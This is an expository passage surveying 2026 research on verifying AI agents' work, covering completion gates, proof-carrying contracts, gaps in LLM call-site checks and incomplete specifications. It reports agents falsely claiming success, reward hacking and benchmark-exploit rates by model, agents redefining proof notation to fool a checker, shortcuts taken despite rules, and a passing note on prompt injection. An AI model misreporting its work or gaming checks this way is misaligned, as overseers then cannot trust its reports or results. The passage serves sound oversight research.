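An agent can claim to have met a contract's checkable conditions when it hasn't, so the designer has to decide who checks the claim and on what evidence. Two designs from late 2026 don't let the agent judge its own compliance. In one, a separate program marks the task as done only after checking the result itself. In the other, the agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call can't break the contract.

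### False reports of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that the job was done. It might, for example, confirm a refund that was not in the database. Advani found these cases by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "all set", and a manual check of 200 runs agreed with the results 91.5% of the time.

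The rate was only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check whether the fix worked. Agents may claim success less often when somebody can contradict them immediately. But the telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require testing more settings of this kind.

A common safeguard is to have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges and measured how often each one gave a false success a higher suspicion score than a real success. No judge exceeded 65%, where guessing would get 50%, even when it had the correct task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen, so it could help pick out runs for a person to review. Newer models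 may do better than the older ones tested, but a judge that reads only the transcript still can't check the database independently.

### Separating the work from the verdict

Organizations have long separated doing a job from accepting it, as when software companies run acceptance tests before releasing a change. In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) build this separation into a multi-agent system. A worker agent can only propose that a task is complete. A verifier that can read the work but not change it then accepts the claim or withholds acceptance.

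The verifier accepts a claim only if eleven conditions hold. For instance, the claim must have enough evidence, its information must be current, and somebody must be responsible for the task. If a condition is unclear, the system withholds the claim, which engineers call failing closed. The design also keeps hypotheses and exploratory notes separate from the accepted facts that can support a completion, which requires something like the typed records described earlier.

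Of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in acceptance. Nguyen and Tran stress that this isn't a task success rate. About 98% of the entries came from a single reporting source, and only 17 came from production use. They also ran an advisory checker, which would have blocked 518 claims, only two of them correctly. The paper describes a sensible design in detail but can't show that the gate improved results, because it doesn't compare the system with one that lacks a gate.

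### How a completion contract works

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, keep the gate but base its verdict on the live state of the service the agent is using. Their *completion contracts* work as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, an operator (a person or a managing program) fills in a template. It states a condition on the service, a start time, a deadline, who is responsible and what to do after a failure.
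2. The agent receives the task in ordinary language and does the work.
3. A separate program reads the state of the service at regular intervals until the deadline. It can't change anything, it ignores the agent's account, and the agent never sees its readings.
4. The program returns *Fulfilled* if a reading met the condition by the deadline, *Violated* if the readings didn't show this, and *NotDetermined* if it couldn't read enough to decide. A failed reading never counts as success.
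5. The gate releases the agent's report of completion only after a Fulfilled verdict. Otherwise, the system tries to recover and then checks again.

The deadline matters because a service spread over several sites may accept a request long before it takes effect, so a single check could come too early. If the result arrives after the deadline, the first verdict stays Violated despite the recovery.

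How the system recovers depends on why the agent missed the deadline. In the tests, some agents gave a storage site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and reported no error, but nothing changed. The verifier found no valid request for the right site, so the system called the agent again and supplied the identifier. If an agent made a valid request in time but the data hasn't arrived, the system waits and checks again.

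### What the gate changed

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the design on Onedata, a live service that connects independently run storage sites. The placement task was to copy a file to a named site, and the deletion task was to remove a file from every site. The deadline was 30 seconds. Seven models attempted each task eight times, for 56 trials per task.

The table compares five ways of deciding whether a task was complete. Without a gate and with the service running normally, agents met the goal in 33 placement trials and missed it in 23. They met it in 40 deletion trials and missed it in 16.

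| Basis for the decision | Missed placements accepted (of 23) | Successful placements not accepted (of 33) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Tool errors and service alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

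The last row is zero by definition because the team used those readings to decide which trials had succeeded. The other rows show how much the cheaper methods differ from the readings.

In 20 of the 21 false placement reports, the agent had checked something after making its request. Six agents saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. Another five took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and four mistook the parent folder's size for the file's.

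Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the transcripts, made the opposite mistake. It never accepted a missed goal, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful placements and all 40 successful deletions. This is understandable, because a transcript often contains no proof that the data arrived. A single check of the service was almost perfect for placements, but it accepted more than half of the missed deletions.

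The team then ran new trials with the gate. They added a 35-second delay to half of the 112 placement trials, which made the first deadline impossible to meet. The gate accepted 109 trials as complete, and later readings contradicted none of them. In the other three, the system reported that it couldn't verify the result. All 56 trials without the delay succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. The team also planned 56 deletions. The setup failed for six, and the gate accepted the other 50, again with no later contradiction.

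"Not contradicted" means only that later readings of the same condition agreed with the gate. For placement, that condition was file size, so a damaged copy of the right size would have passed both the gate and the later readings. The study covers honest mistakes, not agents that try to deceive the verifier.

The higher completion rate comes from the recovery procedure, which could make up to three attempts within about two minutes. Choosing the right kind of recovery helped, since always waiting would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal trials. Waiting doesn't help when the agent never made the request. The team reviewed 39 missed goals from trials without the deliberate delay and agreed with the system's diagnosis of the cause in 28. A wrong diagnosis can waste time, but it can't let a false completion through, because the gate still requires a Fulfilled verdict.

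The gate was fairly cheap. It raised spending by 5% to 17% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models the team paid for directly. For example, Sonnet completed five of eight normal placement trials without the gate, at a total cost of $1.57, and all eight with it, at $1.84. These figures exclude the cost of running the storage service. The verifier used about 0.2 seconds of processor time per contract per minute.

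Designers should show the agent the contract but leave the verdict to another program. Orzechowski and colleagues tested the effect of showing the contract in another pair of 56-trial runs on the same day. Agents that saw the exact target, the condition and the deadline missed the goal 8 times, compared with 23 times for agents with the original instructions. Requests for the wrong site fell from ten to zero. But the agents that saw the contract still reported success in six of their eight failures.

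In the archive job, a completion contract would work well for confirming that the old server no longer lists the archive or holds any of its data. But this check comes after the deletion, when it's too late to discover that nobody had tested the copy.

### Proofs that travel with the action

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, is a way to check an action before it happens. The supplier of a program also supplies a mathematical proof that the program is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take a long time, but checking one is mechanical and usually quick. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the proof was found.

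*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to agents. The agent runs inside an *Airlock*, an environment connected to the outside only through a fixed set of tools. Each tool call must come with a proof that it will keep the contract's clauses true. The Airlock generates the statement the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. If the proof fails, the call doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message with the reason.

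In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments, including fees, stay at or below 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

For each tool there is a *model*, which lists every state the tool could lead to. It includes the states during the call as well as the final one. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, and let C(s′) mean that all the clauses hold in s′. The agent then has to prove

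(some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′))

Without the first half, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically because there would be no s′ to check.

Because the agent sees only part of the state, it must prove this for every s that satisfies the clauses and fits what it can see. This is the same standard for "knowing" a statement as in the grid example.

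### One refused call and one accepted call

The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is well within the budget, but nobody has rated the hotel. The model of the booking tool includes a state in which Belvedere is booked without a rating, and that state breaks the third clause. The statement the agent has to prove is therefore false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks for the rating again, it gets the same recorded answer.

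Next, the agent has Hotel Aurora rated, and it gets an 8. The agent then asks to book the first night for at most 900 euros, including fees, so commitments can't exceed that amount. The recorded rating satisfies the third clause, and the booking doesn't disclose the passport, so the clauses hold in every state the model allows. The agent's proof passes, and the booking goes ahead.

The same check stops the agent from complying with a malicious email that asks for the passport. The Airlock blocks the call because the clauses don't allow that recipient, so it doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack.

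A program could enforce this contract with fixed rules instead of proofs, but fixed rules can be unnecessarily strict. A limit of 600 euros per night would keep the three-night total within the budget, but it would also forbid nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, even though their total of 1,900 euros is within the budget too. Some clauses are also too complex for any program to decide every case, but a checker can still verify a proof about a particular call. However, requiring proofs means the agent can't make even a safe call until it, or a separate proving program, has found the proof.

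The world may change while the agent is working on a proof, so between calls the Airlock runs a control routine that reads the state and can end the contract if waiting would become unsafe. Each proof must remain valid after a stated number of these control steps, and it expires if the agent takes longer.

### The commitment and completion theorems

The *commitment* theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It needs four assumptions:

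- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include every state that the real tools can bring about.
- The control routine starts the contract with all the clauses true, and then keeps them true.
- The Airlock runs as specified, so it executes exactly the call that the agent proved safe, and only once.

The clauses are true when the contract starts, and neither the control routine nor an accepted call can make them false. So they are true at the start of every step.

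The *completion* theorem covers how a contract ends. It can end in at most one of three ways:

- It is void because the conditions for starting didn't hold.
- It is settled, which is possible only if the goal held when settlement began.
- It is terminated because the control routine found an agreed reason, such as an approaching deadline.

In the travel example, the Airlock holds 300 euros for the agency. When the agent asks for the money while the visa is pending, the Airlock rejects the request. After the consulate grants the visa and the agent has booked all three nights, the Airlock releases the money, and the family can't withhold it. Once a contract with a deadline has started, settlement or termination begins by that deadline. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal or that the bank will complete the transfer.

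Both theorems are about the Airlock's records. Ciliberto and colleagues can extend them to the outside world only if the clauses are strong enough to give the protection the parties want and the records keep describing that world accurately. For example, if a hotel charges more than the maximum the agent agreed to, the records can show spending within the budget even though the family has paid too much.

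Finally, the agent must have no other way to act. If it could also change the family's mailbox directly, for example, the tool models would have to cover everything it might do there. In a properly isolated environment, the guarantees apply to every agent, including a hostile one, so the parties don't have to examine a new agent before using it. Ciliberto and colleagues also give the definitions and proofs in a form a computer can check.

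### Clauses that need judgement

No formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family. For clauses that depend on such judgments, the parties choose an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, when they sign. Its verdict counts as the truth for the purposes of the contract. Recording each verdict stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a favorable answer.

The theorem therefore guarantees that each booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on borderline and misleading examples, but haven't done so yet. For these clauses, their design has the same weakness as using a model to judge transcripts, except that everyone knows in advance which model will judge and what evidence it will receive.

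### How far to trust a small checker

Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. Only Lean's *kernel*, a fairly small program, has to be correct for a proof to be trustworthy. A talk published by Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in different languages. Differences between their results can expose bugs that using only one kernel could miss.

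Two bugs fixed in July 2026 show why this is useful. Either one could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, which could then be used to prove anything. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so the recommended method for checking possibly dishonest proofs wasn't affected.

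Ramana Kumar found the other bug, which Lean fixed six days later. It affected even the recommended method. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. According to the notes for another Lean release, further bugs affected the recommended method unless people also used an outside checker such as nanoda.

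These bugs matter more for contracts than for ordinary mathematics, because an agent working for another company may have a reason to cheat. Using several checkers makes cheating harder but not impossible. An agent can also tamper with the statement instead of exploiting the checker. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents redefined notation in a Lean submission system, so that the checker verified something trivial. The Airlock can prevent this by writing the statement in the kernel's language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

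### Can AI systems find the proofs?

AI systems have become very good at formal proofs. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a proving system around Claude Fable 5, a standard model from Anthropic. The system proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also proved or disproved 597 of 600 statements about program code from an industrial collection.

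The system still has trouble with harder problems about code. The team generated new statements about programs originally written in Rust and sampled 2,000 of them. The system proved 52.7% of the sample within 30 minutes each. The rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases but only 31.0% for explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false, so 52.7% could understate the system's ability.

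Given more time, agents can prove very large collections of lemmas. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Kan found that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run several operations at once. It also proved 72 lemmas that people hadn't yet transferred to the Lean version of Iris. These results are for a well-organized set of lemmas that somebody else had already stated.

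Agents find it harder to organize a large proof themselves. *Maestro* (2026) notes that a long proof involves repeatedly dividing the problem into parts, and even a broad search can miss the one division that works. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 multi-module software projects. It concluded that the agents mainly struggled to organize the whole project, since they could already prove individual statements well.

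This favors Proof-Carrying Contracts during ordinary work, because the agent has to prove something about only one call at a time. Booking Hotel Aurora requires comparing two numbers and checking a recorded rating, which Lean can largely automate. The results on Rust programs are weak evidence of how often a travel agent would get stuck, though. Building an Airlock is more like the large projects, because somebody has to model every tool and prove that the control routine is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules so that people don't have to repeat this work for every contract.

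They haven't measured how often agents would find the required proofs in time, how much this would cost, or how many useful tasks the agents would finish. The closest evidence comes from Soteria, but its proofs concern simpler rules, and it's unclear how much the proofs contributed to its results.

### What each design trusts and stops

| | Completion contract | Proof-Carrying Contract |
|---|---|---|
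| Time of the check | After the agent acts, until a deadline | Before every tool call |
| What people must trust | The condition, the verifier and its readings of the service | The clauses, the proof checker, the tool models, the Airlock and any expert |
| The agent tries to delete the archive before a restore test | Doesn't stop it | Refuses the call, if a clause requires the test |
| The agent reports a deletion that didn't happen | Withholds the report | Refuses settlement, if the records match the server |
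| The service accepts a request but acts on it late | Detects the delay | Handles the delay only if the tool model includes it |
| The agent tries to act through another route | Needs separate limits on the agent's tools | Blocks it through isolation |
| The conditions miss what people wanted | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Tests with agents | Two tasks and seven models | None so far |

Orzechowski and colleagues did separately limit which tools the agents could call. These limits blocked 117 calls, including 64 to an operation that offered another way to copy the file.

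A completion contract needs an accurate reading of what a service did on one occasion, but a tool model has to be right about everything the tool could ever do, which is much harder to establish. In the incident with the 48,000 deleted files, if a model of the deletion tool had left out junctions, an agent could have given a valid proof that it would delete only the test copy. The Airlock would have accepted the proof, and the live files would still have been lost.

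For the archive, proofs would probably add little, because an ordinary program can check the contract's precondition and invariant before each deletion. A completion contract can then confirm that the files are gone. Proofs are more useful when another company supplies the agent, or when fixed rules would forbid too many safe actions.

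## Do the contracts people write say what they mean?

A verifier enforces only the conditions somebody wrote down. The archive contract has no condition about who uses the archive. If the auditors are still reading the archive on Friday morning, the agent can delete it and still satisfy every condition. Neither a completion gate nor a proof would prevent the deletion. Recent studies suggest that omissions like this are common and that agents sometimes exploit them.

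### Contracts around a model's answer

Many programs now hand part of their logic to a language model. A coding agent, for instance, uses a model to choose which tool to run next and then runs it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *LLM call site* for a place in the code where the program builds a request, sends it to a model and acts on the reply. The study covered 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems. Of the models' outputs, 48% decided what the program did next or ran as code, and in 73% of those cases no person saw the output first.

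A model's reply can vary between runs, so the program needs its own conditions before the call, in the prompt and on the reply. For example, if the model picks a tool, the program should check that it is one of the available tools.

Reading the code shows which conditions a program has, but a missing condition leaves no trace. Weng and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol play four separate roles:

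1. The first agent read the call site and described its job: what goes in, what should come out, and what the program does with the result. It left out how the code does this.
2. The second agent saw only that description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed conditions to prevent them. It kept a condition only if it could name a failure that would otherwise happen, if the condition wouldn't reject a legitimate reply, and if no other condition already covered it.
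3. The third agent saw only the code and listed the conditions the code enforces.
4. The fourth agent compared the two lists.

The second agent's list is the expected contract, and the third agent's is the implemented one. Keeping the agents apart matters because anyone who reads the code first tends to miss what its developers missed. Three of the study's authors reviewed each step, in full or on a sample, and agreed closely.

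At 82% of the call sites, the program checked something both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions were unmet, and only 26 of 492 sites (5.3%) satisfied their whole contract. The program usually did check the right property, but only for some values or on some code paths. Another 15% of the expected conditions were missing entirely. Conditions on the reply were unmet most often (72%), because programs tended to check a reply's format but not its meaning. One popular coding agent has an optional safety check that uses a model to assess whether an action complies with a security policy, but the program approves the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable.

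The 5.3% figure adds little to the 63%, though it sounds much worse. A typical contract has about four expected conditions. If each had a 37% chance of being met, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 2% of the time. The expected contracts are also judgements about what a program needs, made by a model and approved by the researchers. Another team might have written shorter ones.

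### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues also grade each condition by how strongly the program ensures it. The last column shows their levels for one condition from the archive contract.

| Level | Meaning | "Delete nothing outside the archive" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never checks | An instruction in the agent's prompt |
| Code-checked | The program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | A program compares each target's real location with the archive's before deleting |
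| Capability-bound | The model has no means of breaking the condition | The deletion tool has access only to the archive |

A prompt-only condition fails whenever the model makes a mistake or obeys an instruction an attacker planted in its input. A code-checked condition fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound condition fails only if someone set the limit incorrectly.

Programs enforced 78% of their implemented conditions at one of the two stronger levels. But 67% of the conditions that applied to the prompt were prompt-only. In 268 cases, the condition concerned only the form of the reply, which code can always check. For example, a trading agent prompted its model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checked only that the reply contained a tool call.

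Capability limits were the rarest, with only 25% of the conditions that called for one having it. Another 40% had a code check instead. Developers also did not concentrate their effort where mistakes would matter most. At call sites where the model's output decided what the program did next, 61% of expected conditions were unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

### What the gaps did at runtime

Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps through the code and excluded 83% as harmless to security, often because the gap arose before the model had replied or because another check stopped the bad value. For 114 gaps, enforcing the missing condition would have blocked or narrowed a path from a bad reply to a harmful effect.

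These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying defects, and 38 of those caused the predicted effect when the team tested them. Some required an attacker, while others needed only an ordinary model error. Small patches that enforced the missing condition stopped the original failure in all 38 cases, and in 23 the team found no remaining variant. The team reported all 38 defects privately to the systems' maintainers.

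Of the 22 defects that didn't cause harm in the tests, 15 were harmless only because the model, or its provider's safety filter, declined to produce the bad value. A developer could lose that protection by switching models. The tests used a single model, so they show that the defects can cause harm but give little evidence of how often they do.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. Testers often have no reliable or practical way to decide this, which is called the *oracle problem*. A goal contract acts as an oracle for the agent's work, but someone must still judge whether the contract itself is right. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that ultimately only the user can judge this, because only the user knows what they meant.

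Even short requests can be ambiguous. A program asked to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it might drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4].

Lahiri proposes judging a specification by whether it is *sound*, meaning it accepts every correct result, and *complete*, meaning it rejects every wrong one. A program can estimate both from examples with known answers. It first checks that the specification accepts the right answers, then alters them and counts how many of the altered answers the specification rejects.

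In one case, experts had rated a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists, a and b, as strong. It required a result without repeats, in which

x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

This says that everything in the result must be in both lists. An empty result always satisfies it, even if the lists share many elements. With "⇔" in place of "⇒", every shared element must also appear in the result. Automated testing found this mistake, but somebody had to supply the right answers for the examples it used.

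### Why contracts stay incomplete

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that real contracts almost never do. A buyer might agree to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side writes down that the farmer is excused if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas.

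They list several reasons for such gaps. People can't foresee every situation, and writing down even the ones they foresee may cost more than it's worth. Some conditions are too hard for a court to verify. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train AI systems, are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that errors in specifying them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

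When people make contracts, law and custom supply the missing terms. A program that compares checksums can't use either. The agent might be able to, since a language model has probably read enough about auditors to ask before deleting their files. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps this way. But an agent that fills gaps in its contract with its own judgement is again partly deciding what counts as success.

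The argument is about reward functions, which have to score everything an AI system might do, but a goal contract can be useful with a narrower scope. An incomplete invariant still blocks whatever it prohibits, so "nothing else is deleted" protects the other files even if the contract has no clause about auditors. An incomplete postcondition is more dangerous because the agent is trying to make it true and may do so in a way nobody wanted.

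### Passing the test without doing the job

Benchmarks give the best evidence of how often this happens, because their tests work like postconditions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) includes executable contracts for 555 business tasks, such as handling a customer's order. Sixteen agent systems each satisfied between 64% and 84% of the contracts. Grading only the agents' replies would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points for the four systems examined in detail.

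In one run, the agent's reply, its tool calls and their order all passed, but the agent had processed the same purchase twice. The contract caught this only because it included the customer's loyalty points, which stood at 310 instead of 155. Banerjee and colleagues checked each contract by confirming that a reference solution could satisfy it. This is good evidence that a contract can be satisfied, but it doesn't show that the contract would reject a wrong result.

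Models can exploit many tests when they try to. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which researchers told three models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because they were following instructions, this figure measures the quality of the tests, not how the models normally behave.

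Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, studied runs without such instructions. They checked 3,810 passing runs for violations, in which the agent knowingly exploited the test setup or misrepresented its work to pass. The table shows how many of the tasks each model passed on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, involved a confirmed violation.

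| Model | Passed tasks with a violation (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 |

The sharp drop in violations in the newest models is encouraging, but these models may not have had the same access to information that the benchmark was supposed to hide. That access accounted for most of the violations, so Luo and colleagues don't credit the drop to better alignment. The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of the tasks it passed, and four Claude models had them on 1% to 4%.

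Telling agents not to take shortcuts has had mixed results. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on data-analysis tasks that each contained an optional shortcut. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Doing so raised the public score but did not help on hidden data about new cases. Agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

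An explicit rule against such shortcuts, given only in the prompt, reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Six of the seven agents showed in at least 88% of these runs that they had recognized the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain the shortcuts. All seven are older than the newest models in Luo and colleagues' study, so current agents may respond better.

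Tests can miss more when the job is larger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but every model still did worse on them than on the visible ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had large gaps too.

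Zhao and colleagues call this entire gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, an agent that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may simply have written faulty code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. Whether the agent cheated matters a great deal for deciding how far to trust it, but the immediate problem for someone relying on the contract is the same either way, because the software doesn't work even though the postcondition holds.

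### Can models write the contracts?

If writing conditions by hand is slow and people forget some, a model could draft them. Orzechowski and colleagues tried this with the completion contracts for their file-storage service. Using one fixed prompt, a model reconstructed the correct contract for all 112 goals, 56 for copying a file and 56 for deleting one. But every goal followed one of two templates, so the model only had to recognize the type of task and fill in details such as the file's name. The team treats free-form requests as a separate problem.

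In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write full preconditions and postconditions for 40 small programs described in ordinary English, a task closer to free-form requests. A full condition is both sound and complete. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, "the result is in the list" is only a partial postcondition, because the smallest number would pass too.

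None of the models got every task right. They did better on preconditions, but only 19 of the programs had any, and most of those were simple. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better on programs this small. Wrong conditions were also hard to spot, which is a more lasting concern. Automatically generated tests exposed mistakes that the researchers' 765 handwritten tests had missed.

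Models can do well when the source text is precise. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a 2025 system that translated the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, then used those to generate programs that provably read the data correctly. Such standards are meant to define every field, whereas somebody who asks an agent to delete an archive "once it has been safely copied" hasn't said what counts as a safe copy.

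According to *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), existing methods mostly check that a formal condition is well formed and plausible, and do little to test whether it captures the original intent. A model could therefore draft an archive contract that passes these checks but leaves out the auditors.

### Templates, shared modules and concrete questions

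Orzechowski and colleagues' design reduces the risk by having an operator choose a reviewed template and confirm the details before the agent starts. A company could review one deletion template carefully and use it for hundreds of archives. If the company learned during one job that the template should have mentioned auditors, adding that condition would protect every later job. This works well for recurring tasks, but a one-off request may have no suitable template.

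Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for their proof-carrying contracts, and these modules spread the work of review in a similar way. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant for a whole software module can replace hundreds of conditions on its separate functions, so people have far less to read. Weng and colleagues want the makers of agent frameworks to supply safe defaults, such as rejecting any tool that the program didn't offer. Every agent built on the framework would then have that check, even if its developer never thought of it.

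Repairs also need to be tested. One of Luo and colleagues' fixes blocked the recorded shortcut, but an agent in a new run reached the same hidden information another way. They therefore recommend running new agents on each repaired task and auditing the runs that pass. In their three case studies, no agent reached the hidden information after the final repairs.

People may find it easier to confirm a contract from concrete examples than from formal conditions. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from the same request and finds inputs that make their outputs differ. It then asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method suits people who know what they want but can't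 express it formally.

For the archive, the system could ask, "If an auditor opened a file yesterday, should the agent still delete the archive?" The person responsible could answer immediately, even if they would never have thought to write that condition. But a person or a model still has to come up with the question. Weng and colleagues' method of deriving a contract blind might help. A second model, given the purpose of the job but not the draft contract, might list "nobody still needs these files", and comparing the two versions would reveal the omission. Weng and colleagues applied the method only to existing programs, and it can't find a condition that both models miss.

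## Does the record show what the model believes?

A contract can require a record with the status "fact" before the agent deletes anything. In most designs, though, a language model writes at least part of that record. The model could write "the copy is complete" while basing its decision on something else, and the record would then mislead anyone who relied on it.

An overseer can treat a record as a readout or as a commitment. A readout describes, accurately or inaccurately, the state of the model that wrote it. A commitment is a statement the agent must act in line with, and software can enforce it whatever the model's state.

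### One number behind sixteen answers

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use the working definition that a model has a belief if assuming so helps predict what it will do. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models decided whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and forecast the results of social science experiments.

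Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts set a threshold for acting in one of three equivalent ways. For a 20% threshold, a prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above 20%, offer a bet that wins four points or loses one, or state that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who only wants the best average result should use the same threshold in all three.

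Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. For a decision prompt j, the assumption is

logit Pr(the model acts) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

where logit(z) is the log-odds of z. The fitted numbers α_j and β_j determine how strong the belief must be before the model acts and how sharply its choices change around that point. Because β_j has to be positive, a stronger belief can only make action more likely.

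For each new case, the researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, which would fail if the answers were unrelated. The predictions were good for the most capable models, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For these models, the predictions also held up on domains and kinds of prompt that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula, so z is more than a summary of answers they had already seen.

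For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This supports storing a confidence with a record, at least for one-off judgements by strong models. The confidence may still be miscalibrated, since a model can act consistently on a wrong belief. Weaker models were much less predictable, and many needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

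### Information missing from the report

A model's stated probabilities still leave out some of the information that it uses when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They described patients to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The model stated the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

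Suppose a model states 30% for a hundred patients and diagnoses the condition in twenty of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model has worked out about these patients, the twenty should turn out to be ill no more often than the other eighty. Yamin and colleagues write this as

a ⊥ θ | p

which means that once the stated probability p is known, the action a gives no further information about the patient's true condition θ.

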